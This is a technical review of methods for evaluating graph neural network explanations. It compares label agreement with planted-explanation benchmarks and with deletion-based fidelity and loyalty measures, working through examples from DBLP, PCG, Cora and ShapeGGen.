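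Per-label agreement suits explanations better, because a model of this kind usually predicts each label separately and each prediction has its own top contributors. Jaccard similarity also penalises a neighbour for labels that have nothing to do with the prediction. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a friendship network in which a user shares few interests with any one friend, but the friends together determine all of the user's interests. Suppose the user has five interests and five friends, and each friend shares a different one of those interests and has four others. The Jaccard similarity is then 1/9 for every friend, but if the model predicts each interest from the one friend who shares it, per-label agreement for $k=1$ is 1 every time.

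Predicting labels separately also avoids the complication of competing classes. Each label's score goes through its own sigmoid function, so the label's probability doesn't depend on the other scores. A neighbour can then affect that probability only through the label's score, so ranking neighbours by their contribution to that score is the right choice.

### One author and one protein

In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating Graph Neural Additive Networks for Multi-Label Node Classification*, Vlas (2026) adapted GNAN to nodes with several labels and trained it on two of Zhao and colleagues' graphs. DBLP links 28,702 authors who have written papers together, and its four labels are research areas. PCG links 3,233 proteins that interact, and its 15 labels are phenotypes (observable traits associated with the protein). Homophily is 0.76 in DBLP and 0.17 in PCG.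 Nodes in both graphs tend to have few labels. In DBLP, 85.4% of authors have exactly one, and proteins in PCG have 1.93 on average.

For each graph, Vlas chose one correctly predicted node and drew the other nodes around it, sized in proportion to their contributions. For the DBLP author, 88% of the top contributors shared the label in question. For the PCG protein, only about half did, and many contributed negatively.

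The DBLP and PCG explanations come from the same formula, and in both the contributions add up exactly to the score that the network computed. The lower label agreement for PCG therefore cannot mean that its explanation is less faithful, although someone who graded explanations by label agreement would conclude that the DBLP explanation is much better. The difference in agreement must come from the two graphs, the two trained networks or the choice of nodes.

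GNAN's formula gives all direct neighbours of a node the same weight, and the network never sees their labels. It therefore can't have learned to down-weight different-label co-authors in DBLP, which is how Vlas interprets their negative contributions. A co-author's contribution is negative because the co-author's words count against the label, which is evidence in its own right.

Node size reflects the magnitude of a node's contribution, so the top contributors include some that lowered the score. In the DBLP example, every top contributor with a different label lowered the score, so agreement among those that supported the label was 100%. The PCG figure might also rise if it covered only supporting contributors, but the thesis does not report them separately.

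### Half is a lot when the label is rare

The chance level also differs between the two graphs. Vlas computed a homophily for each label, the probability that a neighbour of a node with that label also has it. This probability ranges from 0.56 (data mining) to 0.79 (databases) in DBLP and from 0.07 to 0.41 in PCG. Vlas does not state which label the two example predictions concern, so their lift over chance is known only as a range.

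| | DBLP | PCG |
|---|---|---|
| Top contributors with the label | 0.88 | about 0.5 |
| Per-label homophily | 0.56 to 0.79 | 0.07 to 0.41 |
| Lift | 0.09 to 0.32 | about 0.09 to 0.43 |

Relative to these rates, PCG does not look worse than DBLP. For the rarest PCG labels, 50% agreement would be far more remarkable than 88% agreement for any DBLP label.

These rates are averages over whole graphs, not the chance levels for the two chosen nodes. Vlas deliberately picked nodes with mixed neighbourhoods, so their chance levels may be lower than the averages.

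The contributors may also be several links away, where the rates for direct neighbours no longer apply. In *Per-Node k-Hop Label Homophily Predicts GNN Accuracy in Multi-Label Node Classification*, another TU Delft bachelor's thesis, Guzun (2026) found that the Jaccard similarity of DBLP authors falls from 0.755 for direct co-authors to 0.576 at two links and 0.501 at three. If some of the top contributors in the DBLP example were not direct co-authors, the 88% would be further above chance than the table suggests.

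The top contributors in DBLP are probably mostly direct co-authors. The learned distance function falls to 0.46 of its starting value at one link and is near zero at six. The formula divides the value at each distance among all nodes at that distance, so Vlas is mistaken to read 0.46 as the weight of a single neighbour relative to the central node. By Guzun's count, the average DBLP author has about five direct co-authors and 35 nodes at two links. Even if the distance function did not fall between one link and two, a node at two links would have only a seventh of a direct co-author's weight.

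In PCG the distance function hardly falls. It is still 0.79 at one link, and only 35% of the total influence comes from within two links, compared with 78% in DBLP. Dividing by the number of nodes at each distance can then give a remote protein more weight than a direct neighbour. If the distance function were completely flat, a protein alone at the greatest distance from the central one would have twenty times the weight of each of twenty direct neighbours. Some of the top contributors to the PCG prediction may be remote proteins of this kind.

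### Two hand-picked nodes and one weak network

The comparison uses only one node per graph. Vlas doesn't say how many top contributors there were, but 88% would fit seven out of eight, in which case one fewer matching neighbour would have given 75%. Samples this small can't give a reliable estimate of the average agreement in either graph, but a single exact explanation with low agreement is enough to show that the two can occur together.

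The PCG network also performs poorly. Its average precision, which measures how well a network ranks nodes with a label above those without it, was 0.160, compared with 0.148 for a feature-only network and 0.210 for a GCN. Random ranking would give about 0.13, the average frequency of the labels. On DBLP, GNAN reached 0.850, compared with 0.350 for the feature-only network and 0.893 for the GCN.

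It is therefore hard to know what the PCG example represents. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the network almost never assigns a label. Its F1 score, which combines missed labels and false alarms, is 0.016 for the most common label. About 200 proteins in the test set carry that label, so this score corresponds to about two correct assignments. If "correctly predicted" means that the example protein passed this threshold, the protein was very unusual.

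Vlas also trained the network three times on different splits of the data. On DBLP, the ten most important features were the same every time and the distance functions had a correlation of 1.00. On PCG, the average Jaccard similarity between the top-ten lists was 0.37 and the correlation was −0.26. Each explanation is exact for the network it came from, so the instability comes from differences between the trained networks. Another training run on PCG might well give the same protein different top contributors and a different label agreement.

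A further test set the ten most important features to zero and compared the loss with that from ten random features.

| Loss of average precision | DBLP | PCG |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most important features set to zero | 0.399 | 0.003 |
| Ten random features set to zero | 0.016 | 0.003 |

On DBLP, the prediction clearly depends on the features that the explanation ranks highest. The PCG result is harder to interpret because the graph has only 32 features, so ten random ones include about three of the top ten on average. The network's precision on PCG is also close to that of a random ranking, so it can't fall much. The test changes features across the whole graph and leaves every link in place, so neither result concerns neighbours.

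Exact explanations of a weak network can look just as bad by other standards. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues compared GNAN's node scores with planted explanations in two sets of artificial graphs. On a scale where random scores get 0.5 and perfect ones get 1, GNAN got 0.71 and 0.45. Its prediction errors were more than three times those of a GIN on one set and about fifty times on the other. The blurring of node scores may partly explain the low explanation scores, since these were whole-graph tasks. But if a network has not learned the planted pattern, an exact explanation of its predictions need not highlight that pattern.

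### Seven neighbours out of 52

*Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the chance level for the chosen node is known. Its additive network works on hypergraphs, where one link can join more than two nodes. The network uses a learned weight for each neighbour instead of a distance function, and most of these weights are zero.

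Their example is a node in NTU2012, a collection of 3D models. Of its 52 candidate neighbours, 15 share its class, so the chance level is 0.29. The network gave a non-zero weight to seven of the neighbours, all of which share the node's class. Seven neighbours picked at random would all share it about once in 21,000 attempts, so chance is not a plausible explanation, but this is again a single node that the researchers selected.

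The explanation is less complete than GNAN's. A small attention network computes the weights from the nodes' representations, and the weights stay fixed after training. Given the weights, the prediction is an exact sum, but the sum doesn't show why a neighbour received its weight. A neighbour's contribution is its weight multiplied by the output of the feature functions, which can be negative, so a neighbour with a large weight may count against the class.

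Perfect agreement also doesn't show that the neighbours matter much to the network's performance. When Feng and colleagues trained the network on NTU2012 without any neighbours, the area under its precision-recall curve, a measure close to average precision, fell only from 93.2% to 92.2%. The weights do identify influential neighbours, since removing the neighbour with the largest weight lowers the predicted probability 12.2 times as much as removing a random one.

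## Experiments on graphs with planted explanations

Exact explanations are available only for networks that add up one term per node. To test explainers on other networks, researchers train a network on a graph with a planted explanation and measure how much of the planted part each explainer finds.

The planted part is often a "house", five nodes joined as a square with a triangle on top. In *Zorro*, Funke and colleagues used houses on an artificial graph called BA-Community. The graph has two communities, with houses attached to random nodes. Each community has four of the eight classes, one for the nodes outside the houses and one each for the top, middle and bottom nodes of a house. For any node in a house, the whole house counts as the correct explanation.

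Two common scores are precision, the share of the selected nodes that belong to the planted part, and recall, the share of the planted part that the explainer selected. Accuracy, the share of all nodes that the explainer correctly sorts into house and non-house, is misleading because most nodes are outside the house. On BA-Community, an empty explanation had an accuracy of 0.84, higher than GNNExplainer's 0.81. An empty explanation is wrong only on the house nodes, so these make up about 16% of the nodes within reach, and five random nodes would have a precision of about 0.16.

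A perfect explanation in this graph has an average label agreement of 0.2, because a top node shares its class with none of the other four nodes in the house, and a middle or bottom node shares its class with one. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar graph, BA-Shapes, with just two classes, inside a house and outside it. With those classes, a perfect explanation has an agreement of 1. The houses have the same shape in both graphs, so the difference comes entirely from how the experimenter defined the classes.

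### Links added to misclassified papers

House-shaped motifs are rare in citation graphs, so Rathee and colleagues tested explainers on Cora and CiteSeer by planting links in the real graphs. They trained a network, took the papers it misclassified, and added links, which they called decoys, from each one to ten training papers of its true class. They then retrained the network and kept only the papers it now classified correctly, since the switch is evidence that the network used the new links. An explainer should rank the ten added neighbours of each remaining paper highly.

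For a GCN on Cora, 79 of the 88 misclassified papers switched to the right class. On CiteSeer, 229 of 329 did. Each score below is the share of the ten decoys that an explainer placed among its top 20 nodes.

| Explainer (GCN) | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Gradient × input | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Random ranking (estimate) | 0.22 | 0.22 |

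PGM-Explainer fits a simple probabilistic model to the network's responses when some nodes' features change. The last row is an estimate based on another result from Rathee and colleagues. When they kept every node with an above-average score, GNNExplainer selected about 100 nodes, almost all of those within reach, and 11% of them were decoys. At that rate, 20 random nodes would contain about 2.2 of the ten decoys.

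Precision in this test cannot exceed 0.5, because only ten of the 20 selected nodes can be decoys. GNNExplainer's precision of 0.42 on Cora is therefore close to this limit. Zorro is hard to compare with the other methods because it determines the size of its own explanations. It found 80% of the decoys on Cora but selected 45 nodes on average.

The gradient methods do far worse than chance on CiteSeer, and Rathee and colleagues do not explain why. The sign of the gradient may be the cause. In a GCN without non-linear functions, a node's gradient is the strength of its connection to the central node multiplied by a fixed number for the predicted class. If that number was negative and the evaluation kept the sign, the best-connected nodes would rank last.

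### Does the test reward picking same-class neighbours?

It does, but distance matters even more. A typical Cora paper has about four neighbours, so adding the ten decoys gives it about 14, all of which fit into the top 20. An explainer that lists direct neighbours before more distant nodes would find all ten decoys without using the network or any class labels, and would beat GNNExplainer's 0.84. This works for any paper that started with at most ten neighbours.

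With $k=10$, class begins to matter. Suppose one of a misclassified paper's four original neighbours shares its class. Listing the 14 direct neighbours in random order would put an average of 7.1 decoys in the top ten. Listing the same-class neighbours first would raise that average to 9.1, because ten of those 11 neighbours are decoys. Ranking by class alone, regardless of distance, would do poorly, since most of the decoys' own neighbours also share the class and are within reach.

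Rathee and colleagues chose every decoy for its class, so the planted explanation has an agreement of 1 by construction, and a good result in this test can't be evidence for label agreement. A useful control would add links to same-class papers with their words deleted. These papers would match the decoys in class and distance but carry no evidence for the prediction. A faithful explainer should rank them below the decoys, while a rule based on class and distance could not distinguish the two.

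The switch to the right class also doesn't show that the network needed all ten decoys. Something in the altered graph helped, but three decoys may have been enough, and an explainer that returned only those three would have a recall of 0.3. Retraining also changes the network itself. Ten decoys for each of 329 papers add 3,290 links to CiteSeer's roughly 4,550, and a network trained on such a different graph may classify some of these papers correctly for reasons that have little to do with their own decoys. Removing one paper's decoys and running the retrained network again would help to show whether its prediction depends on them.

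Some results are also based on very few nodes. GIN misclassified only six papers on Cora, and the perfect recall of three explainers there was measured on those six. Rathee and colleagues advise using the test with care, because links that change a prediction are not always easy to find.

### Houses in a "heterophilous" graph

Agarwal and colleagues built ShapeGGen to generate many kinds of graph with planted explanations, including heterophilous ones. It starts with about 1,200 house-shaped subgraphs (houses), grows a small group of nodes around each, and then joins the groups so that every node has one or two houses next to it. A house counts as next to a node if at least one of the house's nodes is a direct neighbour of that node. Nodes with one house next to them are in class 0, and nodes with two are in class 1. The main version has 13,150 nodes, two thirds of them in class 1.

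An explanation's score is its overlap with the planted nodes, measured by the Jaccard similarity described earlier for label sets. If ten nodes are planted and the explainer selects ten, five of them correct, the score is 5/15, or 0.33. SubgraphX, which searches for a connected group of nodes with a high Shapley value, scored highest in a test with GIN, at 0.324. A random selection scored 0.148 and GNNExplainer 0.102.

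These scores may be low partly because the planted explanation is larger than the rule requires. The class depends only on the houses next to a node, but under the published procedure the correct explanation includes every house node within three links, because the network has three layers. An explainer that found exactly the one or two decisive houses would lose points for leaving out the more distant ones.

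The second score, unfaithfulness, doesn't use the planted nodes. It keeps the top 25% of the explanation, masks the rest, and compares the network's class probabilities before ($p$) and after ($p'$):

$$1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')}.$$

It is 0 if the probabilities stay the same. If they move from 90% and 10% to 50% and 50%, it is 0.31.

Agarwal and colleagues compared homophilous and heterophilous graphs by changing one setting of the generator from 1 to −1. They report that explanations were 55.98% more faithful on the homophilous graphs, averaged over eight explainers, and conclude that current explainers perform poorly on heterophilous graphs.

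The setting changes the nodes' features but leaves the links and classes alone, so this result doesn't concern heterophily in the sense used so far. At 1, it makes linked nodes of the same class more alike in their features and nodes of different classes less alike. At −1, it does the opposite. The two published versions have the same number of nodes, links and members of each class. The share of neighbours with the node's class and the chance level for label agreement are therefore the same in both. The experiment cannot test whether different-class neighbours matter more when links mostly join different classes.

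The comparison may not show that explainers work better in the homophilous version, either. If a node's same-class neighbours have similar features, masking some of them changes the average little, whichever ones the explainer keeps. A random explanation would then also become more faithful. A fair comparison would report how much more faithful each explainer's explanations are than random ones in both versions. It would also report their overlap with the planted houses, which this comparison leaves out.

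### BetaExplainer and newer tests

*BetaExplainer* (Sloneker, Patel and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that learns a probability distribution over each link's importance instead of a single score. The method adjusts these distributions until the network's output on the weakened graph is close to its original output. The spread of a distribution indicates how certain the importance estimate is.

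BetaExplainer was tested on graphs from ShapeGGen. Its paper describes the heterophilous graph as having more links between nodes with one house and nodes with two, which doesn't match the generator's published procedure. On this graph, BetaExplainer was significantly more faithful than GNNExplainer and SubgraphX. Its overlap with the planted links was also higher than GNNExplainer's, but not significantly.

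As Sloneker and colleagues mention, BetaExplainer leads on faithfulness because it minimises the same divergence that the unfaithfulness score measures. The overlap is therefore the more independent test.

The comparison has two further weaknesses. Sloneker and colleagues report the best-performing subgraph for each dataset, not an average over many nodes, so the result is weak evidence about a typical node. Their settings also probably prevented GNNExplainer from learning. They ran it for 200 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001. Adam, the optimiser it normally uses, changes each mask value by roughly the learning rate per step, so no value could change by much more than 0.002. The final ranking would then be close to the random initial ranking.

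More recent work improves the procedure but does not address heterophily. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) tests explainers on five sets of graphs with known explanations, four of them sets of molecules. Earlier studies trained one network and ran the explainer ten times. This study also retrains the network each time, because networks that differ only in their random starting weights can respond quite differently to the same explainer. Its tasks classify whole graphs, so there is no central node whose class the neighbours could share.

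Two other comparisons don't use planted answers. *GnnXemplar* (2025) covers homophilous and heterophilous graphs, but it scores explanations by how well they reproduce the network's predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) includes BA-Shapes, Cora and a graph of GitHub users, and applies the same measures to all of them without using the planted houses in BA-Shapes as the correct answer. A convincing test for heterophilous graphs would have to plant different-class neighbours and show that they decide the prediction, and none of these studies does that.

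### High scores on an untrained network

Funke and colleagues saved their GCN at several stages of training on BA-Community and ran the explainers on each version. One would expect the explainers to find few house nodes at the start, because the untrained network has not learned about houses. The precision of the top five nodes was as follows.

| Explainer | Almost untrained (epoch 1) | Fully trained (epoch 2,000) |
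|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Gradient × input | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Zorro | 0.00 | 0.94 |

The gradient identified the planted houses almost perfectly when the network's weights were random, and slightly less well after training. A high score on this graph therefore doesn't show that an explainer has revealed anything the network learned. Funke and colleagues suggest that the network only needs to distinguish the two communities.

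The gradient can find a house without any training because of the GCN's structure. In a two-layer GCN without non-linear functions, each node's gradient is its connection strength to the central node multiplied by a factor that is the same for all nodes. The weights affect only this factor, so training can't change how the nodes rank by gradient size. The connection strengths come from the scaling formula given earlier, applied twice.

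Take the hardest case, a bottom node that also links the house to the rest of the graph, through an outside node with ten links. The connection strengths are:

| Node | Strength |
|---|---|
| The central node itself | 0.23 |
| The other bottom node | 0.17 |
| The two middle nodes | 0.15 and 0.13 |
| The top node | 0.07 |
| The outside node | 0.05 |
| Any other node | at most 0.03 |

The top five are the five nodes of the house. The house has many links within it and few to the outside, so most short paths from a house node stay inside. Any method that ranks nodes by how closely they connect to the central node will do well on this task.

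Zorro's 0.00 is arguably the right result, because a network with random weights may well predict the same class whatever a node's neighbours look like, and then no house node is needed to preserve the prediction. Zorro's precision also followed the network's accuracy more closely than any other method's as training went on. With the less strict of Zorro's two settings, the rank correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.07 for the gradient and −0.73 for GNNExplainer.

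This correlation is a proposed measure of explanation quality, on the assumption that a better network gives better explanations. Funke and colleagues conclude that the assumption doesn't always hold. The untrained network is more useful as a control. If an explainer scores 0.94 before training, only a higher score could be evidence about training, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

### When the network uses something else

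A more basic objection to planted explanations, mentioned earlier, is that the network may predict the class in some other way. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) raise it in the title of *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber et al., 2021) also lists how researchers generate artificial data as a common pitfall, along with the choice of score and the presentation of the explanation.

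Agarwal and colleagues summarise three pitfalls that Faber and colleagues identified. The graph may contain redundant evidence, so that the network needs only part of what the experimenter planted. The network may be a weak predictor that never learned the planted rule. The planted part may also be so easy to find that a trivial method succeeds, as with the houses above.

Planted evidence can be redundant. Suppose a node belongs to class A if it has a house next to it, and a particular node has two. A single house is enough for the prediction, but an explainer that returns only the house the network relied on will miss half of the planted nodes. Agarwal and colleagues' overlap score allows for several correct answers and counts the best match, but this helps only if the experimenter has thought of all of them.

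A shortcut can be harder to notice. If every node outside the houses had at least five links and every house node had at most four, a network could recognise house nodes perfectly by their number of links. A faithful explanation would then not need to include the whole house, and an explainer that always returned the whole house would score perfectly despite being unfaithful.

Molecules provide a real example in which the planted answer does not match the network's behaviour. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' datasets, the task is to recognise molecules with a benzene ring, so the ring's atoms are the correct explanation.

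| Explainer | Overlap with the ring | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 0.371 | 0.513 |
| Random | 0.108 | 0.513 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.044 | 0.182 |

SubgraphX had the highest overlap of all the explainers, yet its explanations were no more faithful than random ones. Integrated gradients, which add up the gradients as the features grow from zero to their actual values, had the lowest overlap and the best faithfulness. So at least one of the two scores isn't a good guide to what the network used. The network may have relied on atoms outside the ring, perhaps on those that distinguish molecules without one. But the faithfulness score may be unreliable instead, because masking most of a molecule creates an input unlike anything in the training data.

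### Checking that the network learned the rule

Supporters of planted explanations have several replies, the simplest of which is to use only networks that predict well. According to Amara and colleagues, the networks in Faber and colleagues' study had accuracies between 0.81 and 1.00. High accuracy shows that a network has learned something, but the network could still be using the shortcut based on the number of links, which also gives perfect predictions.

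Rathee and colleagues address this by requiring the prediction to change, as in their test with added links. Their decoys have the problems described above, but the principle is sound. Checking each planted link separately would make it even stronger.

*GInX-Eval* (2023) tests the planted answer alongside real explainers, as a method called Truth that gives the planted links the highest scores. It also includes Inverse, which reverses those scores, and Random, which ranks links at random. If Truth doesn't score well above Random on a test of faithfulness, either the network doesn't depend on the planted links or the test is poor. In both cases it would be a mistake to grade the other explainers against the planted answer.

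Another reply is that planted answers and tests of the network's behaviour tend to agree. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations based on Counterfactual and Factual Reasoning* (2022) scores explanations by whether the selected part is necessary for the prediction and whether it is sufficient. On BA-Shapes, another artificial graph and a set of molecules, explainers that ranked high on this score tended to rank high on overlap with the planted answer. This is reassuring about the average ranking of explainers on those three datasets, but it doesn't show that the planted part is the right explanation for each node. The results for benzene also show that the two rankings can disagree.

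These replies work best together. If a network predicts well, removing the planted part changes its predictions, and its explanations differ before and after training, then an explainer that misses the planted part has probably made a mistake. To test label agreement, the experimenter would also need to plant neighbours of several classes, so that an explainer can't find them by class alone.

### The right class but the wrong subclass

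The same question arises outside graph learning for explanations by similar examples, which present the training examples most relevant to a prediction. Hanawa and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, proposed minimal requirements for such explanations. One is the identical class test, which requires the most relevant training example to have the class that the model predicted. This is label agreement for $k=1$, with training examples in place of neighbours. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) uses the test and gives its chance level as $1/C$ for $C$ classes of equal size.

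A method that uses only the predicted class can always pass the identical class test by selecting any training example of that class. Hanawa and colleagues therefore added the identical subclass test. The experimenter merges the original classes into larger ones and trains the model only on the merged classes. For each correctly classified test example, the training example the method ranks as most relevant must come from the same original class.

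Their illustration uses CIFAR10, a collection of images in ten classes, merged into animals and vehicles. If the model correctly classifies a picture of a cat as an animal and the explanation is a picture of a frog, the explanation passes the class test but fails the subclass test. CIFAR10 has six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, with the same number of images of each kind. A method that picks a random example from the predicted class would therefore score 100% on the class test but 20% on the subclass test.

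The subclass test also assumes that the model recognises cats and frogs by different features. A model could instead rely on something that most animal pictures share, such as fur or a natural background, and a picture of a frog against the same leaves might then be a faithful explanation for a picture of a cat. The DualXDA paper's version reduces this risk by merging classes at random. If cats and lorries form one class, the model has to learn them separately because they have little in common.

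We could run the same test on a citation network by merging neural networks and genetic algorithms into one class and training a GCN on the result. Suppose a neural-network paper has ten neighbours, six on neural networks, two on genetic algorithms and two on learning theory. An explainer that ranks same-class neighbours first, in random order, has a label agreement of 1 for $k=5$. On average, 75% of its top five are neural-network papers, because six of the eight same-class neighbours are. Ranking all ten at random would give 60%. To show that it does more than match the merged class, an explainer would have to average above 75% over many such papers.

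Like label agreement, the subclass test would fail on a heterophilous graph because the evidence may come from neighbours of another class.

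## Deleting and keeping neighbours to see what the model used

A deletion test removes the top-ranked neighbours and records how the trained network's prediction changes. Unlike planted explanations and subclass tests, it does not depend on what the experimenter thinks the network should use. It also requires no class labels, so it works the same way on homophilous and heterophilous graphs.

### Two kinds of fidelity

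Amara and colleagues use two measures, both called fidelity. Let $\hat y_i$ be the class that the network predicts for central node $i$, $\hat y_i^{\,\text{without}}$ its prediction after the explanation has gone, and $\hat y_i^{\,\text{only}}$ its prediction when nothing but the explanation remains. Then

$$\text{fid}_+ = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\hat y_i^{\,\text{without}} = \hat y_i\bigr], \qquad \text{fid}_- = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\hat y_i^{\,\text{only}} = \hat y_i\bigr],$$

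where $N$ is the number of central nodes and each bracket is 1 if the two classes match. Both measures are shares of predictions that change. A high $\text{fid}_+$ means that the explanations are necessary, and a low $\text{fid}_-$ means that they are sufficient. The characterization score is the harmonic mean of $\text{fid}_+$ and $1-\text{fid}_-$, so it is low if either of them is low. If deleting the explanations changes 20% of predictions and keeping only the explanations preserves 90%, the score is 0.33, although the ordinary average would be 0.55.

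A second version of each measure records the change in the predicted class's probability. A third compares predictions with the true class, for users who want to explain the phenomenon rather than the model. Suppose a network classifies a genetic-algorithms paper as a neural-network paper, then as a learning-theory paper once the explanation is removed. This counts as a change if we are explaining the model, but not if we are explaining the phenomenon, because both predictions were wrong.

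The two linear networks described earlier, with homophilies of 0.9 and 0.1, show how fidelity differs from label agreement. In each, nine of the central node's ten neighbours support the right class, and these nine share the node's class in the first network but not in the second. Each of the nine adds 0.125 to the margin of the right class over the wrong one, and the tenth neighbour subtracts 0.125, so the margin is 1. Zeroing the messages from the top five neighbours in the exact explanation lowers the margin to 0.375 in both networks, although label agreement is 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

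Suppose another explainer ranks same-class neighbours first in the heterophilous network. Its top five consist of the one same-class neighbour and four others, so its agreement is 0.2, twice the chance level. Silencing those five lowers the margin only to 0.625. The exact explanation does better than this wrong one on the deletion test, despite its lower label agreement. The predicted class stays the same in both cases, so the deletion test can distinguish the two explanations only if it uses margins or probabilities.

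### Ten real graphs

Amara and colleagues tested twelve explainers and simple baselines on GCNs trained on ten real graphs: Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed, a graph of Facebook pages, Chameleon, Squirrel, Actor, Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin. Each explainer selected ten links for each of 100 test nodes per graph.

Saliency maps had the highest characterization score averaged over all the graphs. Most methods found sufficient explanations, but few found necessary ones. Only saliency maps, Occlusion and Distance reached a $\text{fid}_+$ above 0.6 in any of the four settings. Occlusion removes one link at a time and records the change, which took about 10,000 times as long as computing a saliency map. Distance ranks links by how close they are to the central node, without using the trained network. A high $\text{fid}_+$ therefore does not by itself show that an explainer has revealed anything about the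 model, and Distance is a useful baseline alongside a random ranking.

The study gives no separate averages for homophilous and heterophilous graphs, but it compares saliency maps with Occlusion on each graph. It names Wisconsin, Actor and Facebook as exceptions where saliency maps did worse at explaining the model. Wisconsin and Actor are heterophilous, but so are Cornell, Chameleon and Squirrel, which are not among the exceptions, so heterophily alone doesn't account for the difference.

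Separate averages would be hard to interpret anyway. The GCN classified 92.6% of Facebook pages and 80.3% of Cora papers correctly, but only 37.6% of Squirrel articles and 28.6% of Actor nodes. On the five real graphs where Amara and colleagues separated right from wrong predictions, explainers generally scored lower on the wrong ones. The graphs also differ in density. Cora has about two links per paper and Squirrel about 42 per article, so the fixed size of ten links can include all of a typical Cora paper's neighbours but only a small part of a Squirrel article's.

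A case study at eBay shows an advantage of fidelity over label agreement. The graph links transactions to the accounts, payment tokens, email addresses, IP addresses and shipping addresses they used, never to one another. A transaction's direct neighbours therefore have no "fraudulent" or "legitimate" label, so label agreement is undefined for them, but fidelity can still be computed. GNNExplainer did best by far on fidelity for correctly predicted frauds.

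Later results suggest that the choice of network also matters. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) applies the characterization score to saliency scores for eight graph-learning methods on eight node-classification datasets, masking the top 10% of links within two steps. Only a few of the methods consistently scored better with these links than with random ones.

### The loyalty measures, step by step

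Llorente and colleagues delete neighbours gradually instead of all at once. They record the class that the network predicts for each test node, right or wrong, and sort the node's neighbours by importance, ignoring those with a score of zero. They delete the top 10%, run the network again and check whether the class is still the original one. Then they do the same for the top 20%, and so on up to 100%. Loyalty at $k$ percent is the share of nodes that keep their class:

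$$l_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\hat y_i^{(k)} = \hat y_i\bigr].$$

The area under this curve summarises it in one number. If predictions never change back, the area for a single node is roughly the share of neighbours one can delete before its predicted class changes. A good explainer ranks the decisive neighbours first, so a lower area is better.

Loyalty is not very informative about the lowest-ranked neighbours, because all the others are gone by the time they are deleted. Inverse loyalty therefore deletes the least important neighbours first, and a larger area is better. Two further measures, loyalty probabilities and inverse loyalty probabilities, use the absolute change in the probability of the class instead of checking the class itself. For these, a large area is better when the most important neighbours are deleted first, and a small area is better when the least important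 are deleted first.

The following results are for a two-layer GCN with self-loops. Each cell gives loyalty, then inverse loyalty.

| Explainer | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.80 / 0.95 | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.83 / 0.96 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.74 / 0.97 | 0.83 / 0.97 | 0.79 / 0.97 |
| PGExplainer | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.86 |

PGExplainer trains a small neural network to score links. On Cora, deleting neighbours from the top of its ranking changes predictions no faster than deleting them from the bottom. On PubMed, deleting from the bottom changes predictions faster. The saliency map's score of 0.86 for inverse loyalty on CiteSeer may be a misprint for 0.96. SmoothGrad, a variant that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, scores 0.96 there, and the two methods score almost the same elsewhere for this network.

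The probability measures give a different picture.

| Explainer | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.26 / 0.09 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.22 / 0.06 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.28 / 0.15 | 0.18 / 0.11 | 0.22 / 0.10 |
| PGExplainer | 0.18 / 0.17 | 0.12 / 0.13 | 0.13 / 0.17 |

Llorente and colleagues conclude from these figures that gradient methods are better in general, but the figures support this only for the second number in each cell, where smaller is better. GNNExplainer is level or slightly ahead at finding the most important neighbours, while saliency maps are clearly ahead at finding the unimportant ones. The choice of explainer therefore depends on whether someone wants a short list of influential papers or wants to know which papers can safely be ignored.

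### Predictions that survive without any neighbours

The end of the loyalty curve shows how many predictions depend on the neighbours at all. The table gives the share of predictions that stayed the same.

| Neighbours deleted | Cora GCN | Cora GAT | CiteSeer GCN | CiteSeer GAT | PubMed GCN | PubMed GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, with self-loops | 73% | 59% | 76% | 70% | 81% | 82% |
| All, without self-loops | 17% | 19% | 20% | 20% | 43% | 29% |
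| All with a saliency score above zero, without self-loops | 61% | 22% | 75% | 31% | 76% | 29% |

With self-loops, about three quarters of the GCN's predictions on Cora stay the same when every neighbour is deleted, because the central paper's own words are enough. For such a paper, an explainer may still list five neighbours from the same field and get a label agreement of 1, even though the prediction is the same without them. Because local homophily averages 0.83, even a random ranking would usually look convincing. Computing label agreement separately for the 27% of papers whose predicted class does change would help.

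A paper's neighbours may have influenced its predicted class even if the class stays the same when they are deleted. The paper's words and its neighbours may each have been enough for the prediction, and the neighbours may have made the network more confident. Across the whole deletion curve for saliency maps, the probability of the original class changed by 0.26 on average.

The 73% also limits what any explainer can achieve. If predictions don't change back during deletion, the loyalty area cannot fall below 0.73, so GNNExplainer's 0.74 is almost the best possible. A straight decline from 100% to 73% would give 0.87, close to PGExplainer's 0.88. Under the same assumption, $\text{fid}_+$ cannot exceed 0.27 for this network, and the characterization score cannot exceed 0.43. Deletion scores, like label agreement, are hard to judge without knowing their possible range.

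Without self-loops, a GCN node that has lost all its neighbours receives no input, so every such node gets the same class. The 17% on Cora are the papers that already had that class.

### Neighbours that only pass messages on

On the Cora GCN without self-loops, deleting every neighbour with a saliency score above zero left 61% of predictions unchanged, while deleting all neighbours left 17% unchanged. Many neighbours that mattered must therefore have had a saliency score of zero.

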